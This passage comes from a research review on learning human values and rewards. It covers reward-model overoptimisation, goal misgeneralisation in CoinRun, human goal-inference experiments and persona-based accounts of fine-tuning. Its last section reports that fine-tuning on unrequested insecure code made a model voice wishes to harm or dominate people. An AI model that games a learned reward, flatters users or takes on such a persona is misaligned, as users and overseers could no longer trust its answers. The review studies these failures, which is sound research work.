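A person could instead say why they prefer one option. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot arm that has to handle the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red in the training data for picking up a cube and always blue in the data for placing one in a bin. The researchers used 1,000 comparisons for each task, then tested the learned reward with the colours swapped.

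| What the reward model learned from | Accuracy on picking, colours swapped | Accuracy on placing, colours swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for that task only | 54% | 83% |
| Comparisons for both tasks | 60% | 82% |
| Comparisons for both tasks, with reasons | 82% | 94% |

The reason given was always that the cube is larger. A language model turns this sentence into a list of numbers, which defines a direction in the space the network uses to describe recordings. The network's description of each recording then splits into a part along this direction and a part at right angles to it. Training pushes the first part to explain the preference and the second to contribute equally to both recordings. The sentence alone can't identify which measurements represent size, because the network learns its descriptions from scratch. But the same sentence accompanies red cubes in one task and blue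 cubes in the other, and only size is consistent with the preferences in both. The reasons therefore seem to work by helping the network use the variety between tasks, which it largely failed to do without them.

Doubling the comparisons per task to 2,000 raised accuracy on picking to 91% with reasons, but improved it only slightly without them. Accuracy was still 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason. When the input was camera images, a reward model that learned from picking alone was right only 17% of the time after the colour swap, so it was mostly following the colour. Reasons raised this to 71% with two tasks and 96% with four. Reasons didn't help with pulling a cube when no images were used, where accuracy was 86% with reasons and 87% to 91% without them.

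A program generated these reasons, and for the cubes they always named the right feature. Real people may give reasons that are incomplete or mistaken. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) collected reasons from real users, who compared short clips of a car-racing game. Users could say that they had rejected a clip because it was unsafe, for example because the car drove onto the grass. One version of the method treats a preference with such a reason as certain and gives an ordinary preference a probability of 75%. The reasons made the car safer in the respects that users had named, but sometimes made it perform worse or less safe in other respects.

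### Learning from biased people

These experiments simulated people whose preferences followed the true reward at least roughly. Chan and colleagues simulated people with eight kinds of systematic irrationality, including optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control over chance events. In small random environments, each simulated person acted on one of 64 possible reward functions. The learner knew the person's exact decision rule and calculated a posterior over these functions.

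Chan and colleagues expected perfectly rational people to be the easiest to learn from. But seven of the eight kinds of irrationality led to better inferences than perfect rationality when the researchers picked the best strength for each kind. Many other strengths made inference harder. A biased person's behaviour may vary more with their goals than a rational person's, which may be the same for different goals.

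One example comes from a driving simulation with four equally probable reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever their preferred speed. A driver who planned only three steps ahead did the same if speed mattered little to them, but went off the road to overtake if it mattered a lot. The learner gave the true reward function a typical probability of 25% after watching the far-sighted driver, the same as its prior, and 50% after watching the short-sighted one. With another method of inference, the learned reward also led to better driving when the demonstrator was short-sighted, with a normalised score of 0.94 instead of 0.86.

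The learner benefits from this only if it knows the bias. When it wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality, its posterior could be worse than its prior, so it would have done better to ignore the behaviour. In one grid world, a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because a larger one is too far away for them to take into account. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one. The damage from such wrong assumptions was much greater than the differences between the kinds of irrationality.

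The learner's model of the person didn't have to be perfect, however. If the learner assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength, it often still did much better than with the Boltzmann assumption. It also did better if it knew the person was short-sighted but was wrong about how, for example if it assumed that the person discounted the future too heavily when they actually planned only a few steps ahead. This agrees with the tests by Hong and colleagues, in which small mismatches caused small errors. But most of these results come from tiny environments where the true reward was always on the learner's list and each simulated person had only one bias, whereas real people have several, some of which nobody has described yet.

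A learner could try to discover a person's biases from data instead. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to imitate how a simulated person plans, so that they didn't have to specify the bias. This could lead to better inferences than assuming the wrong bias. However, they had to replace an exact planning algorithm with an approximate one that a neural network could learn, and this worsened the inferences far more than learning the biases improved them. They recommend combining learning from data with existing knowledge of human biases. Better networks might reduce the loss from approximate planning, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that the learner would still need a normative assumption.

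### Language models with another model as the judge

Experiments on text usually use a large reward model in place of human judgement. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against the smaller reward models and tracked the scores that the large model gave to their answers.

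One way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it rates highest. The true score followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

In the formula d(α − βd), d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. α determines the initial gain from optimisation, and β determines how quickly errors in the learned reward reduce it. The score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, it peaks at 1.25 when the divergence is 6.25, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the formula is d(α − β log d), and the score also rises and then falls.

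If the errors in the learned reward had been independent, normally distributed noise, the true score would have kept rising with the learned one, but more slowly. The decline therefore indicates another kind of error, perhaps like those in the robot tasks. A KL penalty in the reinforcement learning runs acted much like early stopping. It limited the decline but didn't improve the true score at any given divergence.

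With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more data led to higher true scores and less overoptimisation, which means optimising a learned reward so hard that the true reward falls. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but going over the same data four times instead of once made no difference. The threshold of 2,000 may be specific to this experiment. Gao and colleagues found that larger models didn't need many fewer comparisons to pass it, but they note that some of their other results contradicted this.

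Later work used the same design to test remedies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) uses several reward models instead of one, and scores each answer by either the lowest score any of them gives it or their average minus a penalty for disagreement. This is a practical form of pessimism. With it, best-of-n sampling showed no overoptimisation, but reinforcement learning also needed a small KL penalty to avoid it. Training several large models takes a lot of compute, but a version that needs less seems to work about as well. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), a single network with three separate outputs achieved a true score similar to that of three full models.

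Ensembles help if the models disagree where they are wrong. If every training example shows the larger cube in red, all the models may learn to prefer red, and their agreement would not be evidence that they are right.

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They prove that the expected gain in true reward is at most

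σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

M is the number of comparisons, K is the permitted KL divergence, σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across responses, and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses. The learner has no information about the others, so it can't expect to do better than pick the best response it has information about. The logarithm appears because the best of m draws from a normal distribution is, on average, roughly σ√(2 log m) above the mean, which grows very slowly with m. If p = 1 and K isn't the limiting factor, 1,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9σ, and a million allow at most 5.4σ.

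The formula also suggests how hard to optimise. The permitted divergence, K, should grow in line with log(pM), so a thousand times as many comparisons would justify raising K by only about 7. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter judge, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the true score.

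The proof assumes that the true rewards of different responses are independent, so a response that nobody has compared is average in expectation. In Reacher, however, unfamiliar behaviour was much worse than average. A developer can therefore use the formula to estimate how much improvement a given amount of data will support, but not the risk of a disaster in situations the data don't cover.

Reward models have a well-known tendency to favour long answers, an agreeable tone and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), because these often accompany good answers in the training data. In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) penalise a reward model during training if its scores correlate with such features. This improved its accuracy on datasets where the patterns no longer held. But designers have to list the features in advance,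 so the method can't protect against patterns nobody has noticed. It might also overcorrect, since a longer answer is sometimes better because it contains more useful information.

### A correct reward and a wrong goal

Even a perfect reward function doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn the right goal. In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that received a reward of 10 for getting the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent often missed it but still ran skilfully to the end.

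The reward was correct in every training level, so this isn't an error in reward learning. But the ambiguity is the same as in the other examples, because "get the coin" and "go to the right end" earned the same reward throughout training. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study that repeated the basic experiment, the standard agent trained on 100,000 different levels. The coin was at the right end in every one, so the variety didn't help distinguish the two goals.

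Agents made the mistake less often if the coin was in a random place in more of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent learned to collect coins anywhere in a level after training with coins spread evenly over only the rightmost 20%. In most of those training levels, the coin was not exactly at the end, so running to the wall was not a reliable way to get it.

Designers can't deliberately add such levels if they don't know which features to vary. *CoinRun* describes an agent that kept learning, without reward information, in levels where the coin had moved, and that reportedly went for the coin. Such unlabelled experience can show an agent that the coin and the right end are separate, but the agent still needs a prior assumption, or an answer from a person, to decide which one the designers wanted.

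## Studies of how people infer each other's goals, and of human choice data

The CoinRun agent's training was consistent with two goals, only one of which its designers wanted. People often resolve similar ambiguity about each other's goals after seeing only a few movements, which suggests that they start with useful assumptions. Psychologists have tried to identify these assumptions by comparing people's judgements with those of Bayesian models.

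### Goals in a maze

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed 16 participants 99 short animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals. Each animation stopped partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. In the models, the dot usually takes the shortest route to its goal but sometimes errs, as in the Boltzmann rule. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each goal, so the method is Bayesian IRL with a very short list of candidate goals.

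In some mazes, a wall had a gap on the direct route to goal B. When the dot went around the wall anyway, participants thought B was less likely to be its goal than when the wall was solid. Suppose, for illustration, that a dot heading for either of the other goals goes around with probability 0.8, and one heading for B with probability 0.1. One detour then cuts the probability of B from 33% to 6%. Unlike the ten walks in the park, this detour helps distinguish between the hypotheses, because the dot did not take the direct route to B when it was open.

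The best model allowed the dot to change its goal along the way. Its predictions correlated at 0.97 with the average ratings, compared with 0.82 for a model with one fixed goal. In a second experiment, another 16 participants saw longer paths and judged what the dot's goal had been earlier. The correlations were 0.95 for the changing-goal model and 0.57 for the fixed-goal model.

A crude rule, that the goal is probably whatever the dot last moved towards, did almost as well as the best model, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.91. The evidence that people consider the whole route therefore comes mainly from a few trials in which the last movements fitted A and B equally well but the earlier route favoured A. Participants in these trials rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while under the rule they were about equally likely.

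The best-fitting probability that the goal changed after each step was 0.25 in the first experiment and 0.65 in the second. Asking about the past in the second experiment may have made people more likely to assume such changes. There was therefore no single human prior for a designer to copy, even in nearly identical mazes.

### Wanting a truck that isn't there

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) studied how people interpret the actions of agents who may be wrong about the world. In one scenario, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it and around a building, sees a Lebanese truck in the only other parking space, and goes back to the Korean one. Participants concluded that he wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find it behind the building, although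 no Mexican truck appeared in the scene.

The full model evaluates combinations of desires and beliefs. In the model, the student sees whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs rationally and prefers shorter walks. The researchers compared the model's inferences with the ratings of 16 participants in 73 scenarios. In a second experiment, 176 participants saw only a person's path and had to infer where three food carts were. The table gives the correlation between each model's inferences and the average ratings.

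| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Location of carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Person always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Direction of movement only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Leaving out false beliefs also made the model worse at predicting judgements of desire, which supports the view that people infer beliefs and desires together. The figure of 0.91 for desires is less impressive than it looks, because the scenarios fell into seven broad types, and within each type the model's predictions were almost unrelated to the desire ratings, though these ratings also varied little there.

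### What the prior consists of

The full model's prior over desires and beliefs was roughly uniform, so it did not favour any truck in advance. One walk could still reveal a lot because the model also assumed that the student wanted food from one of three trucks, kept the same tastes during the walk, and walked no further than he needed to. The experimenters gave participants much of this information by explaining the scene and listing the trucks to rate. In ordinary life, an observer has to think of the possible goals first. If the student had gone behind the building to look for a friend, a model that considered only food would have inferred the wrong goal, just as the learner in the park missed the roses.

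Some of the assumptions appear early in life. In research that Baker and colleagues review, six-month-olds treated simple human motions as directed at a goal. Infants in their first year also expected a moving shape on a screen to take an efficient route to its goal when its surroundings changed. By about age five, children seem to assume that people weigh rewards against costs. These early assumptions could explain why adults need so few observations, but they can still be wrong.

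None of these experiments could check whether the observers were right, because the dots and the student had no desires. Agreement between people and a model is evidence that they share assumptions, not that the assumptions are true. In the maze experiments, participants still seem to have expected the dots to take short routes, even though the cover story described them as intelligent aliens. That may be a reasonable guess about an unfamiliar creature, but the experiments could not test it.

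The agreement may also be narrower than the correlations suggest. Except for the US residents who took part online in the food-cart study, the participants came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's subject pools. People in other cultures might not draw the same conclusions, as suggested by the differences that Armstrong and Mindermann cite between Americans and Indians. The food-truck analysis also left out five of the original 78 scenarios because they didn't fit the assumption of a rational agent.

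Baker and colleagues argue that people probably plan efficiently when they walk to get food, but that observers may also assume efficient planning in situations where people plan badly. They suggest this is why demonstrations of human irrationality are so surprising. A system that copied this human prior would presumably make the same mistake.

### Temptation and ignorance

People make allowances for some irrationality when they infer each other's goals. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a learner that allows for the possibility that a person has false beliefs or discounts the future hyperbolically. In the paper's model, a reward d steps away is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, so the reward becomes much more tempting as it gets close.

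In an invented example with k = 1, a doughnut is worth 6 and a meal at a café is worth 12. One doughnut shop is three steps away. The café is six steps away in another direction, with a second doughnut shop four steps along the route. At the start, the café has a discounted value of 12/7 ≈ 1.7 and the nearer doughnut 6/4 = 1.5, so the walker sets out for the café. At the door of the second shop, the discounted values are 6 for the doughnut and 12/3 = 4 for the café, so the walker goes in. Evans and colleagues call such a walker naive. A sophisticated walker foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

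If the learner knows k and the value of the doughnut, the naive walk implies that the café is worth between 10.5 and 18. The walker would have gone to the nearer shop if the café were worth less, and would have resisted the doughnut if it were worth more. With k = 0.5, the range is 9.6 to 12. If k is below about 0.17, no value explains the walk, and the learner has to treat it as a random error. The value the learner infers therefore depends on how strong it thinks the bias is.

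Evans and colleagues compared their learner with human judges in three experiments. In the first, 120 participants who had already seen the agent go to a vegetarian café twice gave the highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In the second, 71 participants without this background wrote their own explanations. They more often mentioned false beliefs (the agent didn't know about the closer shop) or a preference for one doughnut shop over the other. The learner and the participants agreed on the three leading explanations in each case.

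In the third experiment, 50 participants saw an agent choose doughnuts twice and the café once. The learner gave a probability of 59% that the agent preferred the café, and 54% of the participants chose that answer. A learner that did not allow for time inconsistency would have inferred a preference for doughnuts. With 50 participants, though, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points, not the 7 that the paper reports, so the result is compatible with an even split. The two percentages also measure different things, since participants who were each 59% confident in the café would all have chosen it.

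Observers who conclude that the agent "really" prefers the café are also making the normative assumption that temptation doesn't count. Evans and colleagues recognise that human judgement is an imperfect standard and call for alternatives.

### People who teach on purpose

Someone who knows a learner is watching may act differently in order to teach. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, consider a robot that has to learn whether walking on grass is acceptable. If it is, an ordinary walker chooses grass or pavement with equal probability, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it's acceptable. If it isn't, both keep to the pavement.

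Suppose the robot starts with even odds that grass is forbidden, then sees someone on the pavement. The probability that grass is forbidden rises to two-thirds if the robot assumes the person is an ordinary walker, and to one if it assumes the person is a teacher. A robot that mistakes ordinary walkers for teachers will therefore wrongly conclude, with certainty, that grass is forbidden when it observes half of the walkers who consider grass acceptable. Mistaking teachers for ordinary walkers only leaves the robot less certain than it could be.

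Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds in any task where the person and the robot share the same payoff U. Call a robot "literal" if it assumes ordinary behaviour and "pedagogic" if it assumes teaching. Then

U(teacher, pedagogic) ≥ U(teacher, literal) ≥ U(ordinary, literal) ≥ U(ordinary, pedagogic)

The first and last steps hold because each robot is the best response to the behaviour it assumes. The middle step holds because a teacher does at least as well with a literal robot as an ordinary person does. The theorem is a reason to use the literal assumption when the designer doesn't know which kind of person the robot will meet.

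They then used data from an earlier experiment with 60 online participants. Participants moved through a grid where each of three tile colours was either safe or lost them two points. Some earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that another person would learn from their moves, and received a bonus for that person's points. Even with the participants who were teaching, the literal robot inferred the rewards somewhat more accurately than the pedagogic robot, although the difference was not statistically significant. This contradicts the first step of the ranking, so the real teachers can't have behaved as the pedagogic robot assumed.

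One reason for the gap is that only 70% of the real teachers fitted the teaching model better than the ordinary one. In simulations, a similar mix of teachers lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90%, which would still have left it ahead of the literal robot. The rest of the gap must come from other differences between real teachers and the model. The standard model missed something that affected inference, as it did with the people who flew the simulated lander for Hong and colleagues.

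A model that predicted the teachers' actions better didn't help the robot either. Milli and Dragan explain how this can happen with nine demonstrations, three from people with one goal and six from people with another. The better of two models makes the demonstrations four times as probable. Yet when a learner uses it to infer the goals, the correct answers have a joint probability of 12.5%, compared with 14.8% for the worse model. (An exponent in the published proof is wrong, but the conclusion holds with the corrected figure.)

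The reversal in this example depends on the prior. The learner treats the two goals as equally likely, although the second is twice as common in the data, and the worse predictor's error happens to compensate for this. With a prior of one third for the first goal and two thirds for the second, the better predictor gives 14.8% and the worse one 12.8%. So correcting a behavioural model can make inference worse if the model's error was compensating for an error in the prior.

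### What hasty comparisons reveal

The people who compare answers for a reward model may not be teaching or yielding to temptation, but they are often in a hurry. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, describes their choices with the formula

log odds of choosing A over B = η + β × (R(A) − R(B))

Here β measures how much attention people pay to the relevant difference between the two options, and η is a default preference, such as for a familiar format. If people split evenly between two answers, the answers may be equally good, or one may contain a serious flaw that hardly anyone notices. The Bradley-Terry model always assigns the two answers equal value in this case.

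Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. In Xing's example, the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. At one setting, 60% of people choose A over B and 60% choose A over C, but 88% choose B over C because C's faults are much easier to see next to B. The majority chooses the better option in every pair. But when all pairs are equally common, the Bradley-Terry model ranks options by their Borda counts, as in the canteen example. B's average count is 0.40 + 0.88 = 1.28 and A's is 1.20, so B gets the highest learned reward.

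More comparisons of the same kind would confirm this ranking. Xing proves that if attention and defaults are unknown, any set of rewards can explain the choices when combined with suitable defaults. As in the park, the choice between these explanations would depend on the prior.

A few careful judgements can be more informative than hundreds of quick ones, even when the level of attention is known and there are no defaults. By Xing's lower bound, identifying the better of two options whose rewards differ by 1, with at most a 5% chance of error, takes at least 4 comparisons if attention (β) is 1 and at least 325 if it is 0.1.

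Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from language models. The votes covered 74 pairs of models. About 4.2% of the variation in the log odds was cyclic, meaning that no single score per model could produce it. The amount expected from sampling noise was 2.5%. The excess was statistically significant but small, and it weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. It could also arise because different people asked different questions, so it is only weak evidence of uneven attention.

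In a second dataset, each choice has a known right answer, which is rare in data on human choices. In 31,854 trials, 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Their pooled choices followed the Boltzmann form, but β ranged from 0.45 for one person to 2.70 for another. Under this model, when the bars differed by one step, the first person would be right about 61% of the time and the second 94%. A learner that assumed the pooled β of 1.14 for everyone would infer from their choices that this one-step difference was 0.4 steps for the first person and 2.4 for the second.

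Response times helped to show how large the difference between the bars was, whereas a single choice revealed almost nothing about its size. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Annotation platforms could easily record response times. But judging angles differs from judging values, and a quick answer about a subtly misleading text may mean only that the reader missed the problem.

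### Values that never show in behaviour

Studying people's choices more closely can't reveal values they have had no occasion to act on. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalisation problem. For example, he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had to run away from one. A music service can predict a listener's taste from the choices of similar listeners, but there is little such data when an outcome is highly personal or has never happened before.

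His solution starts from the observation that people value many things because of their effects. The scorpion is bad because it threatens health, which people value more fundamentally. A system that knew someone's basic values, and what that person believes about causes and effects, could work out many of the others. For an outcome o, he proposes

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Here r(o) is the value of the outcome o in itself, and the sum runs over the other outcomes x that o affects. Impact is the expected value of what happens to x if o occurs, minus the expected value if it doesn't. Suppose catching flu is worth −100 to Miriam, a vaccination lowers her risk from 20% to 5%, and the injection itself is worth −1. Being vaccinated is then worth 15 − 1 = 14 to her. If she were already immune, it would be worth −1.

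Because a few basic values can settle many particular ones, a system has less to learn, but it still has to learn the basic values. De Font-Reaulx says he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either. His confidence must come from a prior about what almost everyone wants, not from the cousin's behaviour. The structure of values therefore makes such a prior more useful but doesn't replace it.

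He also argues that a system can reason in the other direction, from Miriam's vaccination to her wish to avoid flu. This inference is much less certain, because her employer may require the vaccination, or she may want to protect her grandmother. These explanations predict the same visit to the clinic but different choices if the employer drops the rule or the grandmother moves away. Miriam's choice therefore only partially identifies her values, and knowing that values have an instrumental structure doesn't reveal which structure hers have.

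The scorpion is also an easy case, because it threatens things people value and has no benefit for most of them. The same is true of the unprecedented catastrophes that De Font-Reaulx expects a system to recognise as bad. In harder cases, basic values conflict. For example, a new drug might make people calmer but less curious. If the calm is worth 10, the drug is good if the lost curiosity is worth 8 but bad if it is worth 12. A modest error in one basic value reverses the answer, and people may never have faced a choice that would have revealed the right number.

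The formula relies on the person's beliefs, which may be false. De Font-Reaulx asks whether a system should help someone who smokes only because they think it is harmless, and leaves the question open. He cites neuroscience research that explains motivation in terms of expected value calculations. Even if that research is right, people's opinions about unfamiliar outcomes may not follow consistently from one set of basic values.

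His paper contains no experiment. The food-truck study comes close to a test, since participants inferred a desire for something absent, but they inferred it from an action rather than from other values. A direct test would be to ask people about their basic values and beliefs, use the answers to predict how they would rate outcomes they had never considered, and compare the predictions with the average rating given by other people. The outcomes would need to be ones people disagree about, because a system that knew only the average opinion could already predict how most people feel about scorpions.

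## Language-model experiments: what is learned from small fine-tuning sets

A large language model, like de Font-Reaulx, can predict that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because its training text contains many descriptions of what people want and fear. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large collection of text. They then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a much smaller set of examples, often conversations in which an assistant gives good answers. What the model learns from the small set depends heavily on what pretraining has already made likely.

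### Pretraining as a prior

In an invented example, a developer fine-tunes a model on three labelled actions:

- Stealing a bicycle: bad
- Returning a wallet: good
- Breaking a window: bad

These labels fit the rule that harmful actions are bad, but they also fit the rule that any phrase containing the letter b is bad. Only the second rule would label baking bread for a neighbour as bad. A network that started with random settings would have no particular bias towards the first rule. A pretrained model is far more likely to call the baking good, because people who write about actions judge them by their effects much more often than by their spelling. The three examples fit both rules equally well, so this difference comes entirely from pretraining, which acts as the prior.

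*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) discusses a stricter version of this idea. To predict text, a pretrained model has to represent what kind of person or character (a "persona") might have written it. On the strict view, fine-tuning the model on a response raises the probability of personas who would have given that response and lowers that of the others, much as Bayes' rule would.

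Marks and colleagues consider this view somewhat too strong. They gave Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user tosses a coin to decide whether to ask the assistant a question about dice (heads) or for a program for poisoning a city's water (tails). The model continued the user's text with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many variants of this test, the version without fine-tuning usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. A model that had only updated its beliefs about the assistant's character should still treat the coin as fair.

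The training procedure also differs from Bayes' rule, which counts each example once and gives the same answer regardless of the order of the examples. Developers often go over a fine-tuning set several times, and the result depends on when they stop. It can also depend on how they adjust the network, a choice that has no counterpart in Bayes' rule. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compares full fine-tuning with a less resource-intensive method that trains a small addition to the network, and describes the resulting misbehaviour as "method-conditional".

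A language model's prior is about which text is likely to come next, not which reward function a person has. In most of the experiments below, researchers fine-tune a model on example answers and never ask it to infer anyone's values. The experiments can show which of several possible generalisations the model adopts, but there is usually no true reward to compare that generalisation with.

### A thousand examples

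The best-known evidence that a small fine-tuning set can be enough comes from *LIMA*, by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023). They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Meta model on 1,000 prompt-response pairs. They took 750 of these from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from an existing collection.

Crowd workers then compared the model's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other assistants available in April 2023. They judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46%, Bard's in 58% and those of DaVinci003, an older OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. The model also did better than one of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. These results suggested that a usable assistant might need little fine-tuning.

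Zhou and colleagues explain this result with the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style to use when responding to users. In tests on a smaller model, training on more varied prompts and better responses improved the answers, while adding more data of the same kind had little effect.

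The evidence about values is much weaker. Only 13 of the 1,000 training examples showed the assistant declining a harmful request. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. With so few prompts, the true rate for malicious requests could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Unsafe answers were more likely when the malicious intent was implicit. Many of the test prompts also came from people who had been in contact with the writers of training prompts, which may have made the test easier.

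A later paper, *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), found that the choice of examples matters more than the hypothesis might suggest. It fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model either on LIMA's 1,000 examples or on 1,000 examples of a particular task, such as solving mathematical word problems. The task-specific examples improved performance on those tasks far more. They may have taught the model something new or brought out abilities that the general set had left unused. Either way, 1,000 good answers on assorted subjects don't make a model do as well as it could on a particular subject, and there is no reason to expect ethical judgement to be an exception.

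### Which actions count as similar

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, had agents learn numerical value judgements, whereas LIMA's examples were answers to imitate. In their example, a robot that is penalised by its owner for stealing candy should conclude that other harmful actions are bad too, without having to try them.

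Their agents do this with a fixed table of similarities between actions. An agent predicts the value of a new action from the values of those it has tried, and similar actions count for more. If it has tried only one action, the prediction is simply

predicted value = similarity × value of the action tried

Suppose stealing candy has a value of −2 on a scale from −3 to 3, and the robot is considering stealing medicine. If its table gives the two thefts a similarity of 0.9, the robot predicts −1.8 and avoids stealing the medicine. If the table is instead based on how similar the descriptions are in length, the similarity might be 0.1, in which case the robot predicts −0.2 and may well steal the medicine. The comparison with Bayes' rule is exact here, because the method gives the same average predictions as a Bayesian learner that uses the similarity table as its prior and so expects similar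 actions to have similar values.

To test whether human-like similarity tables are better, Wynn and colleagues wrote 50 short descriptions of actions relevant to justice. People rated how moral each action was from 0 to 100 and how similar the actions were to one another. The researchers also obtained similarity tables from a range of language models. For each table, an agent used it to learn from 25 of the actions over 1,000 rounds, then chose among the other 25 without further feedback.

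Agents whose tables were closer to the human one took fewer immoral actions while learning and made better choices among the new actions. The results were similar for other values, including honesty and fairness. When agents had to learn how difficult each action was, a human-like table gave no significant advantage on new actions, possibly because difficulty varies more from person to person. A human-like table was also not the best for learning the number of characters in each description.

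Wynn and colleagues ran simulations in which they deliberately corrupted the agents' tables of similarities between actions. Agents with badly corrupted tables did worse than a standard method that did not use similarity. They also show mathematically that errors in the similarities between familiar and new actions do more damage than errors in the similarities among familiar actions. A learner has the least opportunity to check the similarities between familiar and new actions.

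The experiment included only 25 actions but gave an agent plenty of feedback, with an average of 40 ratings per action over 1,000 rounds and hardly any noise. The values it learned were averages of 20 people's ratings, so the study shows that a human-like prior helps with widely shared judgements, but not that an agent could learn how one person's values differ from another's.

### Insecure code and old bird names

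Pretrained models can generalise widely from a few examples, even when those examples are bad. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding exchanges. In each one, the assistant's code contained a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. The researchers then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, for example expressing a wish to harm or dominate people, while the original model gave no such answers.

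The researchers also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested for an educational purpose. Neither had this effect, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts. The insecure code was the same, so the effect depended on the reason for writing it.

Marks and colleagues explain the difference by asking what kind of person would write such code. An invented calculation illustrates their explanation by giving the probability of each of three possible characters for the assistant after three examples of insecure code.

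| Character | Prior | P(insecure code), not requested | After three unrequested examples | After three requested examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and careful | 98% | 0.01 | 0.01% | 98% |
| Malicious in general | 1% | 0.8 | 50% | 1% |
| Harmful only when writing code | 1% | 0.8 | 50% | 1% |

A helpful assistant would hardly ever insert flaws without being asked, so three examples of unrequested flaws almost rule out that character. If the user asks for the flaws, all three characters would supply them with about the same probability (0.9, say), so the examples provide no evidence about which one the assistant is. Developers can use this in inoculation prompting, where they change the training prompts to ask for the unwanted behaviour, which makes the model less likely to behave that way elsewhere.

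The table also shows that an assistant that is malicious in general and one that harms people only through code explain the training data equally well, so 6,000 examples would not separate them any better than three. The answers to unrelated questions therefore depend on the prior. The 20% rate of misaligned answers is not necessarily the posterior probability of general malice, because a model's answers can vary for many other reasons.

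Fine-tuning on harmless data can also cause broad generalisation. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models they had fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds answered unrelated questions as if they were living in the 19th century. Marks and colleagues mention one answer stating that the United States has 38 states, which was true only from 1876 to 1889. A person who uses the old names is more likely than others to be writing in the 19th century, and nothing in the training data showed that the change should apply only to birds. The developers of a real system could easily want a model that uses the old names but otherwise answers as if it were in the present.

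### Why the broad solution wins

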